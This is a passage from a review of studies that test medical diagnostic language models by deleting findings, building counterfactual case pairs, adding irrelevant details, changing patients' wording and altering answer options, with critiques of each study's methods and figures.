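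When the remaining evidence can't settle a diagnosis, a model should say so. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) asked models to distinguish two kinds of brain tumour on scans and allowed them to answer "unsure". After the researchers removed the images showing the tumour and the swelling around it, models could still name a tumour type, though how often they answered "unsure" varied widely. A neuroradiologist who examined 30 of the reduced scans answered "unsure" every time. The prompts in the evidence-use audit had no "unsure" option, so even a model given almost no information had to favour one of the diagnoses.

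### A family history that names the disease

An interaction may matter only in a case with few findings, so Liao and colleagues also edited some complete cases. One patient had myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the muscles tire abnormally quickly, and a family history that named the disease. Removing the family history lowered Qwen's margin for myasthenia gravis by 9.50, but the model still ranked the disease first. BioMistral's margin fell by 6.13, and that model switched to another diagnosis.

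A fall of 9.50 means that the probability of myasthenia gravis relative to its closest rival shrank by a factor of about 13,000. Qwen kept its diagnosis only because its original margin was even larger. The phrase therefore inflated both models' confidence, but only BioMistral's diagnosis depended on it. The answers alone would not have shown the phrase's effect on Qwen.

Family history is relevant to the diagnosis, so some fall is appropriate when it is withheld. But the phrase contains the same words as one of the answer options, so a model could match the two without considering the patient's muscles. Replacing the disease name with a description of the relative's illness would help separate the effect of the medical fact from that of the matching words.

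The same type of finding can help in one case and distract in another. Removing information about the skin lowered the margin for lupus, which often causes rashes, by 7.50. In a case of inguinal hernia, where part of the bowel bulges through the groin, the same edit raised the margin for hernia by 2.25. The skin findings had seemed to support hernia when the model was given only a few units, but in the complete case they mainly supported competing diagnoses.

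"No recent travel" also mattered less in complete cases. The researchers edited the travel field in 11 cases where the audit had found a strong effect and 20 where it had found a weak one. When a model had originally diagnosed the case correctly, the edit caused a substantial change 11.6% of the time in the strong-effect group and 5.6% of the time in the weak-effect group.

### Removing a whole category of information

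Removing an entire category of information, such as all laboratory results, leaves fewer findings that give the same information as those removed. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two sets of exam-style questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question without one of six categories: demographics, history of the current illness, past history, physical examination, test results and other details.

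On MedQA, accuracy fell most when the examination or test results were removed, and least when demographics or other details were. On Medbullets, which has harder questions, the history of the current illness mattered most, followed by demographics. Removing a category occasionally helped, as when Gemini models did better on Medbullets treatment questions without demographics. The two rankings differ, which suggests they partly reflect where question writers put the decisive clues. An automatic rewrite may also have changed more than the category it was meant to remove.

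*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of Llama-3.3-70B on 469 cases, 170 of them from MedQA. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory findings, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination.

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses real records instead of exam questions, covering 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV that ended in hospital admission. A model sees only information dated no later than the admission and has to write out the diagnoses recorded for the emergency visit. Another language model checked which of those diagnoses the early record supported, and the main score counts only the 32.7% with direct support. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these records had an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.5 without such training.

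The researchers then removed one source of information at a time from 2,000 visits, without retraining the model. The table shows the change in F1.

| Source removed | All diagnoses | Diagnoses affected most |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | −0.09 | Fracture −0.37, stroke or bleeding in the skull −0.24, pneumonia −0.22 |
| Laboratory results | −0.05 | Acute kidney injury −0.16, heart attack −0.08 |
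| Earlier medical history | −0.03 | |
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | Little change | Atrial fibrillation −0.06 |

This pattern makes medical sense, because doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine in the blood and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from the ECG. Removing the ECG was the only edit that hurt the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. An average over all diagnoses would hide that dependence almost completely. Some disease groups are very small (sepsis has only 15 cases), and the results describe what this particular model relied on.

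The large effect of radiology on fracture diagnoses is also ambiguous, because a radiologist's report often contains the word "fracture". Li and colleagues found that 43% of the directly supported diagnoses appeared in the input, either by full title or with all their main words present. Removing a report can therefore remove the answer as well as the evidence, so the fall in F1 doesn't show whether the model had interpreted the report or copied from it.

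To separate copying from inference, they compared diagnoses that the record stated with those it did not. Models without special training recovered 37–65% of the stated diagnoses and only 3–31% of the others, whereas a clinician recovered 45% and 48%. These figures may be unreliable because they conflict with the paper's main results. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, recovered 83% of supported diagnoses overall, which is impossible if it recovered no more than 65% of either kind.

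In a more drastic test, the researchers removed everything except demographics and the chief complaint. The trained model's F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.34, so it kept two-thirds of its score with almost none of the record. Some chief complaints give the diagnosis away. In the paper's example, the complaint is "SAH, Transfer", and SAH is the usual abbreviation for subarachnoid haemorrhage, the correct diagnosis.

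### Removing more and more of the case

Progressive masking removes information from the same case in stages. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rank the clues in 40 published cases of rare conditions and prepare five versions of each case. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, and HuatuoGPT-o1, an 8-billion-parameter medical model. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses. The three middle rows are calculated from the study's failure figures for each version.

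| Version of the case | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.0 | 77.5 |
| Without the name of the diagnosis | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| Also without the strongest clue | 62.5 | 47.5 |
| With the two strongest clues removed or made vaguer | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Most abstract version | 32.5 | 22.5 |

Ajmal M. and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 32.5% overall, and suggest that some of its success depended on explicit descriptions rather than robust reasoning. But deleting the name of the diagnosis accounted for 30 of those 62.5 points. The complete cases contained the answer, so the 95% score mostly measures the model's ability to read it. A fairer starting point is 65%, and any method would lose some accuracy from there as evidence was removed.

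At the next stage, without the strongest clue, GPT-4o-mini solved 25 cases, one fewer than before. Without the second-strongest clue as well, it solved 12. Either clue may have been enough for many of these cases, so removing either one alone would have made both look unimportant. HuatuoGPT-o1 didn't show this pattern, losing five cases without the strongest clue and two more without the second-strongest.

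HuatuoGPT-o1 diagnosed 31 of the complete cases correctly, and six more only after the clinicians had removed information. *CLExEval* attributes such recoveries to distracting details in the longer text. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* likewise reports that older models such as WizardLM could do worse when given relevant information. Chance could also explain the six cases, because a model with five attempts at differently worded versions of a case will sometimes get one right.

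## Changing decisive findings and adding irrelevant ones

Deleting a finding leaves a case incomplete, so the original diagnosis may still be reasonable. A counterfactual pair removes much of this ambiguity by using two complete cases that differ only in the decisive findings, and therefore in the correct diagnosis. For example, the man with the weak hand has ALS in the original case and cord compression in the edited one. A model that still answers ALS after the edit is wrong, even if the rest of the case fits ALS well. The pair can also expose memorisation, because a model that has memorised the original case and its answer will tend to repeat that answer.

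### Familiar questions with unusual answers

Psychologists call this kind of fixation the Einstellung effect. Familiar features of a problem trigger a habitual solution, which gets in the way of a better one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect in language models.

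In one question, the patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots and makes bleeding in the brain more likely. But this patient's brain is completely absent, so a brain bleed is impossible. Other questions make a treatment look tempting but leave out the information needed to justify it. Of the 100 questions, 53 include the option of seeking more information. Some questions give a test result near or just past a familiar cut-off in circumstances where that cut-off doesn't apply.

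Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%) and OpenAI's o1 (48%). Guessing would score less than 20%. One question involved a doubtful blood pressure reading in a patient with amputated limbs. The usual response is to measure again, and o1 proposed doing so on the forehead with a special cuff, but no such cuff exists. Newer models have replaced all four, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

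A wrong answer on mARC-QA doesn't show fixation, because the questions have no ordinary versions for comparison. The model might instead lack the medical knowledge or misread the question. Kim and colleagues tried to limit failures from lack of knowledge by keeping only questions that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a new medical graduate. They acknowledge that this review doesn't show that the test measures the Einstellung effect.

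On 20 questions, at least three of the five physicians chose a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those questions and 52% overall, so the questions that were hard for physicians were apparently no harder for the model. This suggests that physicians and the model often failed for different reasons, though 20 questions give only a rough estimate.

### How MedEinst builds its pairs

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, supply the comparison that mARC-QA lacks. They built 5,383 counterfactual pairs from the simulated patients of DDXPlus, in four steps:

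1. They started with 226,814 patients and kept those whose correct diagnosis and closest rival were nearly tied, with less than 0.5% between them in the probabilities that come with the dataset.
2. A language model turned each patient's list of findings into a first-person account. This is the control case.
3. A language model picked out the one phrase that most favoured the correct diagnosis over the rival. It then chose a finding of similar weight from the dataset's description of the rival disease, and rewrote the sentence around it. The rest of the account stayed the same.
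4. Three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged each edited case, and the researchers kept the pair if at least two accepted the rival as the new correct diagnosis.

One control case describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast pulse and low oxygen. He and a family member have both had a spontaneous pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) before, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. The edited case replaces his earlier pneumothorax with a deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein that can break off and travel to the lungs. This changes the correct diagnosis to pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The family history of pneumothorax stays in as a distraction.

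### What GPT-5's scores mean

Let $x_i^c$ be the control case of pair $i$, with correct diagnosis $a_i$, and let $x_i^t$ be the edited case, with correct diagnosis $b_i$. For a model $f$ and $N$ pairs, Chen and colleagues calculate three scores:

$$\text{baseline accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i^c) = a_i]$$

$$\text{bias trap rate} = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i^c) = a_i \text{ and } f(x_i^t) = a_i]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i^c) = a_i]}$$

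$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i^c) = a_i \text{ and } f(x_i^t) = b_i]$$

Baseline accuracy and robust accuracy cover all pairs, while the trap rate covers only pairs whose control case the model got right. GPT-5 had a baseline accuracy of 54.30%, a trap rate of 51.87% and a robust accuracy of 15.78%. In every 1,000 pairs, it therefore diagnosed about 543 control cases correctly. After the edit, it kept the old diagnosis in about 282 of those pairs, gave the new one in 158, and gave a different wrong answer in the remaining 103.

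The same calculation gives the following percentages for other models. The last three columns split the pairs in which the model got the control case right.

| Model | Control cases correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Gave the new diagnosis | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 52 | 29 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 61 | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 43 | 29 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 | 46 | 27 | 27 |
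| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45 | 66 | 16 | 18 |

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to the Einstellung effect because they have learned the usual patterns too well. The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't support this. Both switched to the correct new diagnosis 29% of the time. GPT-5's trap rate is higher only because more of its wrong answers were the old diagnosis rather than an unrelated one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the argument better, since it matched GPT-5 on the control cases but switched to the new diagnosis less often.

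### Cases that start out nearly tied

Chen and colleagues chose nearly tied cases so that a model could not find the correct diagnosis just by picking the more probable disease, but this makes the baseline score hard to interpret. If the dataset's probabilities are right and a control case is 40.2% likely to be pneumothorax and 39.9% likely to be pulmonary embolism, nobody could do much better than a coin toss at choosing between the two. If most cases were like this, GPT-5's 54.30% would be about as good as possible, and many of its correct control answers would be luck.

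The labels can't be quite that arbitrary. Chen and colleagues also built a diagnostic system around Qwen3-32B, an open model, and gave it experience from 853 separate training cases. It got 69.49% of the control cases right, compared with 40.25% for Qwen3-32B alone. The control cases must therefore contain more information than the near-tie suggests, although the system may have learned patterns specific to the simulator as well as medicine.

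The edited cases should be easier if the original findings leave two diagnoses almost equally likely. If a past pneumothorax favours pneumothorax over embolism by a factor of five, and a past clot favours embolism by the same factor, replacing the pneumothorax history with a clot history turns even odds into 25 to 1 for embolism. Keeping pneumothorax as the diagnosis would then be a serious error. But in the published example, a doctor might not start from even odds. The man's youth, smoking and family history all favour pneumothorax and remain after the edit. A past clot doesn't rule pneumothorax out, and a doctor would order a scan before settling on either diagnosis.

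The checks don't resolve this. The criterion in the judging prompt was whether the edited case made the new diagnosis "plausible and likely", and a case could meet it even if the old diagnosis was still more likely. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs for clinical plausibility, appropriate diagnoses and similar qualities, and approved 96.1%. But approving a diagnosis is easier than arriving at it, and Chen and colleagues report no score for physicians diagnosing the cases themselves. An unknown number of the answers counted as falling into the trap may therefore be defensible.

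### Real patients who look alike

*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws pairs of real intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV instead of editing text. A model receives 448 recorded items from a patient's first 24 hours, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and outputs whether the patient has a named disease. The benchmark covers 200 diseases.

In the divergence task, two patients have similar records but only one has the disease. In the convergence task, both have the disease but their records differ widely. A pair counts as correct only if the model is right about both patients, so tossing a coin for each patient would score 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct pairs for five of the 13 models.

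| Model | Divergence | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 33.4 | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.4 | 22.1 |

Five of the 13 models did worse than coin-tossing on divergence. This can happen when a model gives similar patients the same answer, since answering "no" for both is always wrong. The models said "no" too often in general. GPT-4o, for example, was correct for 85% of the patients without the disease in question but only 50% of those with it.

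The way Yu and colleagues chose the pairs could also explain the poor results, which they attribute to a reliance on statistical shortcuts. For each disease, they trained a classifier to find the 20 items that best predict it, then matched patients on those items. The two patients in a divergence pair are therefore most alike on the items that should best distinguish them. *MedEinst* puts a decisive finding into every edited case, but a SUP-MIMIC pair may not contain one. Some of the diseases, such as sleep disorders and wear in the neck joints, would hardly show in intensive care measurements. Three physicians agreed that the 448 items were enough for reliable diagnosis, but their agreement doesn't measure how well physicians would diagnose the pairs.

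The cut-off for saying "yes" also explains part of the failure. Each model gave a confidence, and the AUROC calculated from it barely changed between the single-patient task and the paired ones. GPT-4o's stayed at about 0.83, so it could often rank patients correctly even when its yes-or-no answers were wrong. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to the level that balanced false positives and false negatives, between 0.43 and 0.48, raised the share of patients with the disease that GPT-4o detected from 52% to 65%.

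Two further problems limit what the scores can show. Mistral-7B recognised the disease in 15.6% of the patients in the convergence task but is reported to have got both patients right in 28.0% of the pairs, which is impossible if the two figures cover the same patients. Some records also seem to contain the answer. In one published example, the question is whether the patient has cerebrovascular disease, and the model's explanation cites a recorded variable that already marks the disease as present.

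### Irrelevant details in exam cases

The opposite test changes something that should not affect the diagnosis. Passing it is weak evidence of reasoning, as the riluzole rule showed. But if irrelevant changes alter a model's answers more than chance would, the model depends on something other than the medical facts.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, added ten irrelevant sentences to each of 512 diagnostic cases from MedQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the sentences, about topics like hobbies, neighbours and holiday plans, and the researchers inserted them at random sentence breaks. A clinician checked 51 of the cases and found nothing in the additions that should affect the diagnosis. The researchers then asked nine models to name the disease without giving them answer options.

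Accuracy fell most for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which dropped 9.4 percentage points, from 38.9% to 29.5%. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 80.9% to 79.4%, which could be chance. The falls were statistically significant for six of the nine models, and the three exceptions included the two most accurate. Strong models may therefore be much less distractible than the headline figure of 9.4 points suggests.

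Cai and colleagues also tested why the sentences did harm, using two of the weaker models. The table shows their accuracy in each condition.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 38.9 | 40.5 |
| One irrelevant sentence | 35.4 | 38.8 |
| Five | 29.2 | 35.7 |
| Ten | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| Ten, in a single block | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| Blank space in place of the ten sentences | 39.0 | 39.9 |

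Adding blank space of the same length had almost no effect, so the harm came from the sentences' content, not the added length. Five sentences were about as harmful as ten, and scattering them through the case did more harm than keeping them together.

In one case, a 61-year-old man develops kidney failure and mottled purple feet two weeks after doctors put a stent in a heart artery. The probable cause is cholesterol that the procedure dislodged from an artery wall. One of the added sentences says that he recently had granite countertops installed. In its reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B linked granite to silica, noted that silica exposure is a risk factor for scleroderma, and concluded that the man had a kidney crisis caused by scleroderma. Silica dust is a risk factor for people who work with stone, but having countertops installed didn't justify applying that knowledge to this patient. gpt-oss-120b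 mentioned the countertops in its reasoning but dismissed them and gave the correct diagnosis.

Changes of style lowered accuracy less. Rewriting the cases as clinicians' informal speech, with hesitations and converted units, lowered it by at most 3.6 points, and adding medical abbreviations lowered it by at most 3.9. Neither change affected DeepSeek-R1. The abbreviation test is harsher than real notes would be, because the automatic replacement turned "she" into "sh" and "two weeks" into "ll wks".

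### The patient's own words

Patients don't describe their illnesses the way exam questions do. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices. One was a clinician's. The other two were patients', one describing the illness in terms of money and work, the other in terms of family, tradition and metaphor. A second model checked that every original fact was still there, and three physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases found no fact missing or altered.

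All 12 models, which were open and had 3 to 24 billion parameters, did worse with the patients' voices. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinician's voice, 54.6% for the second and 53.1% for the third. In one case of frontotemporal dementia, the clinician's version says that the patient has no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose the correct answer. In the third voice, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations. Both versions give the same fact, but the models seem to have responded to the mention of phantoms and missed the negation.

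The retellings differ in more than voice. The patients' versions are over twice as long, usually add some medically relevant detail, and often leave the age implicit. Singh and colleagues checked each of these differences. The gap was still 6.5 points on the 106 questions where both patients' versions stated the age and added at most one relevant detail. It was 6.8 points on 84 questions where the second version happened to include the whole original case word for word, so missing facts can't explain the gap there. They don't attribute the gap to voice alone, because they generated the patients' versions at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's wording more random, and could not rule that out as a cause.

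Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke narrowed the gap by only 14%. Having the same model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case and then answer from the rewrite helped more. Among the 11 models that could do this, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. Much of the original loss therefore came from how the models read the account, not from a lack of medical knowledge.

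The rewrites also contained invented details, and 34% of them included an age that the patient had not given. About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that models sometimes recall the original question, so memorisation may also have contributed to the scores.

### Typos, tone and medical advice

Irrelevant changes can affect advice as well as diagnosis. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways, such as adding typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, making the language more dramatic or more uncertain, and swapping or removing the patient's gender. It excluded conditions for which gender matters medically. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each message, and another model recorded whether the answer advised the patient to manage at home, see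 a clinician, or have a test or other resource.

A model can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers compared the effect of each change with the variation from repeating the same message. Advice about managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often than that baseline on average, and 13 points more often when the language was dramatic. Wrong advice to stay at home became about 4 points more common. Other answers improved, so average accuracy barely changed and would not have revealed the effect on its own.

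In a second experiment, the same four models diagnosed 1,333 written cases, either directly or through simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average. This fall is harder to explain, because extra spaces lowered accuracy on the written cases by 8.7 points, whereas the blank space that Cai and colleagues inserted had almost no effect. Each of the seven changes lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, although swapping a patient's gender has little in common with adding exclamation marks. Something in the procedure that affected every altered version may account for part of the fall.

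Doctors may also respond to how a patient writes, so a model's sensitivity should be compared with theirs. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gives clinicians and models cases with changes to the patient's gender, the writing style or the format, and compares their treatment decisions. It also points out that a new format can hide or play down clinical information. A different decision might then be reasonable.

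### Trivial facts in psychiatric risk scores

Psychiatry is a difficult setting for such tests because many ordinary facts about a person's life could matter. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models to score the risk that each of 50 invented patients would need hospital care. Each patient had 15 relevant features, such as a diagnosis and a depression rating, and the researchers added up to 50 supposedly trivial facts in batches of five. They used four differently worded prompts and measured how far each patient's average score moved from its starting value, in either direction.

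Panda and colleagues conclude that trivial facts made the scores less stable for all models and prompts, but their results are more mixed. In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, the scores became significantly less stable as facts accumulated. The count falls to 8 under the stricter threshold they set to allow for multiple tests. GPT-4o mini showed the effect with every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with only one.

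They also report that the first five facts caused the largest shift, which may be partly an artefact. The shift at the starting score is zero because that score is compared with itself, but any second set of answers would differ from it a little by chance, even if the new facts had no effect. Scoring the unchanged patients a second time, as Gourabathina and colleagues did with their messages, would have shown how much of the first shift was due to chance.

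Some of the facts, such as exercise, relationship status and skipping breakfast, are not clearly trivial either, since a psychiatrist might reasonably ask about them. The stronger evidence comes from facts that the models weighted in ways that make no sense. In one response, having a driving licence raised the risk score, on the grounds that it was a "potential barrier to accessing care".

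## Removing cues from exam questions: answer options and images

MedQA and most other exam sets give the model a short list that contains the correct answer, but patients don't provide such a list. One question used in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 47-year-old smoker with high blood pressure who suddenly develops severe chest pain and breathlessness. He has weak pulses in the groin and a murmur while his heart is relaxing. The ten options include heart attack, angina, aortic stenosis and the correct answer, aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery).

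Someone who had thought only of a heart attack might recognise the right answer on reading "aortic dissection", because it explains the murmur and the weak pulses. A candidate can also eliminate aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, without having thought of dissection, because stenosis causes a murmur while the heart is contracting.

Options would help even a flawless diagnostician, because they rule out every disease that is not listed. Let $P(d \mid x)$ be the probability of diagnosis $d$ given the case $x$, and let $O$ be the set of options. If exactly one option is correct and the choice of wrong options carries no other information, then for any listed diagnosis:

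$$P(d \mid x, O) = \frac{P(d \mid x)}{\sum_{c \in O} P(c \mid x)}$$

Suppose a patient's findings make the true disease 30% likely and a rival 40% likely. Without answer options, a model that reasons well would choose the rival and be wrong. If the options include the true disease but not the rival, and the three wrong options have a combined probability of 5%, the probability of the true disease rises to 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. Some fall in accuracy is therefore normal when researchers remove the options, however well the model reasons.

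### Replacing the correct answer with "none"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions of each question, with a prompt to reason step by step.

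| Model | Original: correct of 68 | Modified: correct of 68 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 38.2 |

The article's text and table differ on which drop in score belongs to Claude, which to Gemini and which to GPT-4o. This report uses the table because its counts add up. Scores dropped least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering.

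Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same, and that a drop in score suggests pattern-matching. But the new option also changes the task. Licensing questions usually ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "most appropriate" next step, so a candidate can answer by comparing the options. Without the correct answer, the candidate has to decide that the best remaining option isn't good enough, and the question gives no standard for how good it needs to be. The 32 questions dropped after the clinician's check suggest that this judgment is often debatable.

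A model could also work out the right diagnosis, fail to find it on the list and still avoid choosing "none", because exam questions nearly always list the correct answer. No physicians took the modified test, so nobody knows how many would have done the same.

The sample is also small. DeepSeek-R1 lost a net six questions, which gives p = 0.03 on an exact McNemar test if no answer changed from wrong to right, and p = 0.07 if one did. The published 95% intervals all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 74, not 68, so they seem to come from a different version of the question set.

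### "None" with more questions and newer models

Accuracy also fell in a larger set of questions. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) made the same replacement automatically in 1,259 MedQA questions and also tested the models without any options. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the 11 models.

| Model | Standard question | Correct option replaced by "none" | No options |
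|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4 | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8 | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4 | 58.1 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 41.7 | 83.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 65.7 | 4.7 | 73.0 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 62.9 | 26.9 | 74.4 |

Automatic replacement must leave some questions with a defensible listed answer, but these questions don't seem to explain much of the fall in scores. Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies, and it did about as badly on the questions that a clinician had checked.

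MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, chose "none" in only 4.7% of the questions where that was the correct answer. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the model was avoiding the option, and its score is a poor measure of its medical reasoning. The general model it was built from scored 11.1%. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may teach models to answer as if one of the listed answers is always right.

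Another version of the questions asked models to pick out the three wrong options. GPT-5-mini did this correctly more than 90% of the time, but when the questions listed the same three wrong options without the right one, it chose "none" only 72% of the time. It could evidently tell that they were worse than the correct answer, but was less able or less willing to reject them without a better option for comparison. This weakness is different from matching a familiar pattern in the case, but it matters for a system that advises doctors, who may be considering only wrong diagnoses.

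Newer models can still choose "None of the above" too rarely. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) added the option to all 70 of its diagnostic cases, although it was correct in only 18, so the test also detects models that choose it too often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 cases and never in the other 52. Another model, Laya, chose it in 9 of the 18, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where a listed diagnosis was right.

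GPT-6 Sol, run without extended reasoning, never chose "none" in the 18 cases where the right diagnosis was missing. When it had to choose from the original options alone, it gave an answer with at least 90% confidence in 15 of the 70 cases. All 15 answers were correct, so none came from those 18 cases. The numbers are small, but its confidence seems to have contained some information about the missing diagnosis that its choices did not show.

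Models' failure rates may depend heavily on the instructions they are given. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used a prompt that invited models to abstain, then removed either the correct option or the clinical context from MedQA questions. Across the two conditions, Claude Opus 4.8 still picked a wrong option 18–20% of the time, GPT-5.5 12–17% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 6–15%. These rates are too high for clinical use, but they are far lower than those of most models in the "none" tests. The studies used different models and wording, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the invitation to abstain.

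A better score for this kind of test would count only the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) reports such a score alongside the usual one. However, this score still doesn't distinguish a model that misjudges the remaining options from one that tends to avoid answers containing the word "none".

### Removing the options altogether

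Without answer options, a model has to produce the answer itself, but it no longer has to rule out wrong options. Bajwa and colleagues tested this with 162 clinical scenarios from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. They kept each case word for word but removed the options and the final question. DeepSeek R1 fell from 140 correct answers (86.4%) to 131 (80.9%), and Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model, fell from 147 (90.7%) to 144 (88.9%).

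These drops are small, and removing the options may not explain all of them. The prompt also changed, from choosing an answer as a "medical consultant" to giving a diagnosis and a list of alternatives as a "senior clinician". Scoring was stricter too, because a free-text diagnosis had to match the official answer or be a clear synonym. At least for these two models, most correct answers did not depend on seeing the options.

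Cocchieri and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for large models. GPT-5-mini's MedQA score fell by about 4 points when the options were removed and by 22 when "none" replaced the correct answer. If the model had depended mainly on recognising the right option, removing all the options should have lowered its score at least as much. The larger fall therefore seems to come mostly from the "none" option itself.

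The small medical models did better without options, by 7 points for MedGemma-4B and 11.5 for Llama3-Med42-8B. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that wrong options can distract small models. The scoring may also have raised these results, because a language model matched each free-text answer to one of the original options and could have given credit for a vague answer that was only closest to the right one. Human checkers agreed with 95.5% of a sample of 300 matches, which makes large errors of this kind unlikely, but they checked the match to an option, not whether the answer was precise enough by itself.

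Removing the answer options lowers accuracy much more in some specialties. *ROUNDS* (2026) tested seven models on a public set of dermatology cases, and average accuracy fell from 79.7% with options to 44.3% without them. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 79.0% to 25.0%, although it lost only 16.6 points on MedQA. On a private set of dermatology cases, GPT-5-mini fell from 100% to 84.8%.

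A likely reason is that many skin diseases look alike in a written description, so a short list of options rules out most of the diseases that would fit. The formula for $P(d \mid x, O)$ then predicts a large fall even for a perfect reasoner. To show that models depend too much on the options, researchers would need dermatologists to answer the same cases in both formats.

### Triage advice as a letter or in words

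Answer options can also make a model look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, which launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

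*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested whether apparent triage failures depend on the answer format. Three small open models received the 60 cases in patients' everyday language. In one version, the model had to reply with a letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in a few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, or D for going to an emergency department. In the other, it replied freely, and two language models converted its advice into one of the four levels.

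Switching from answer letters to free text raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55.0% of cases with letters and 71.7% in free text, while the larger Gemma 3 12B was right in 81.7% with letters and 71.7% in free text. Qwen3-8B was also less accurate in free text, by 6.7 points, but that difference could be due to chance. An earlier study of larger models by Fraile Navarro and two colleagues found a similar split. In an emergency asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave the right advice in 0–24% of runs with letters and 100% in free text, but two Claude models showed no such drop with letters.

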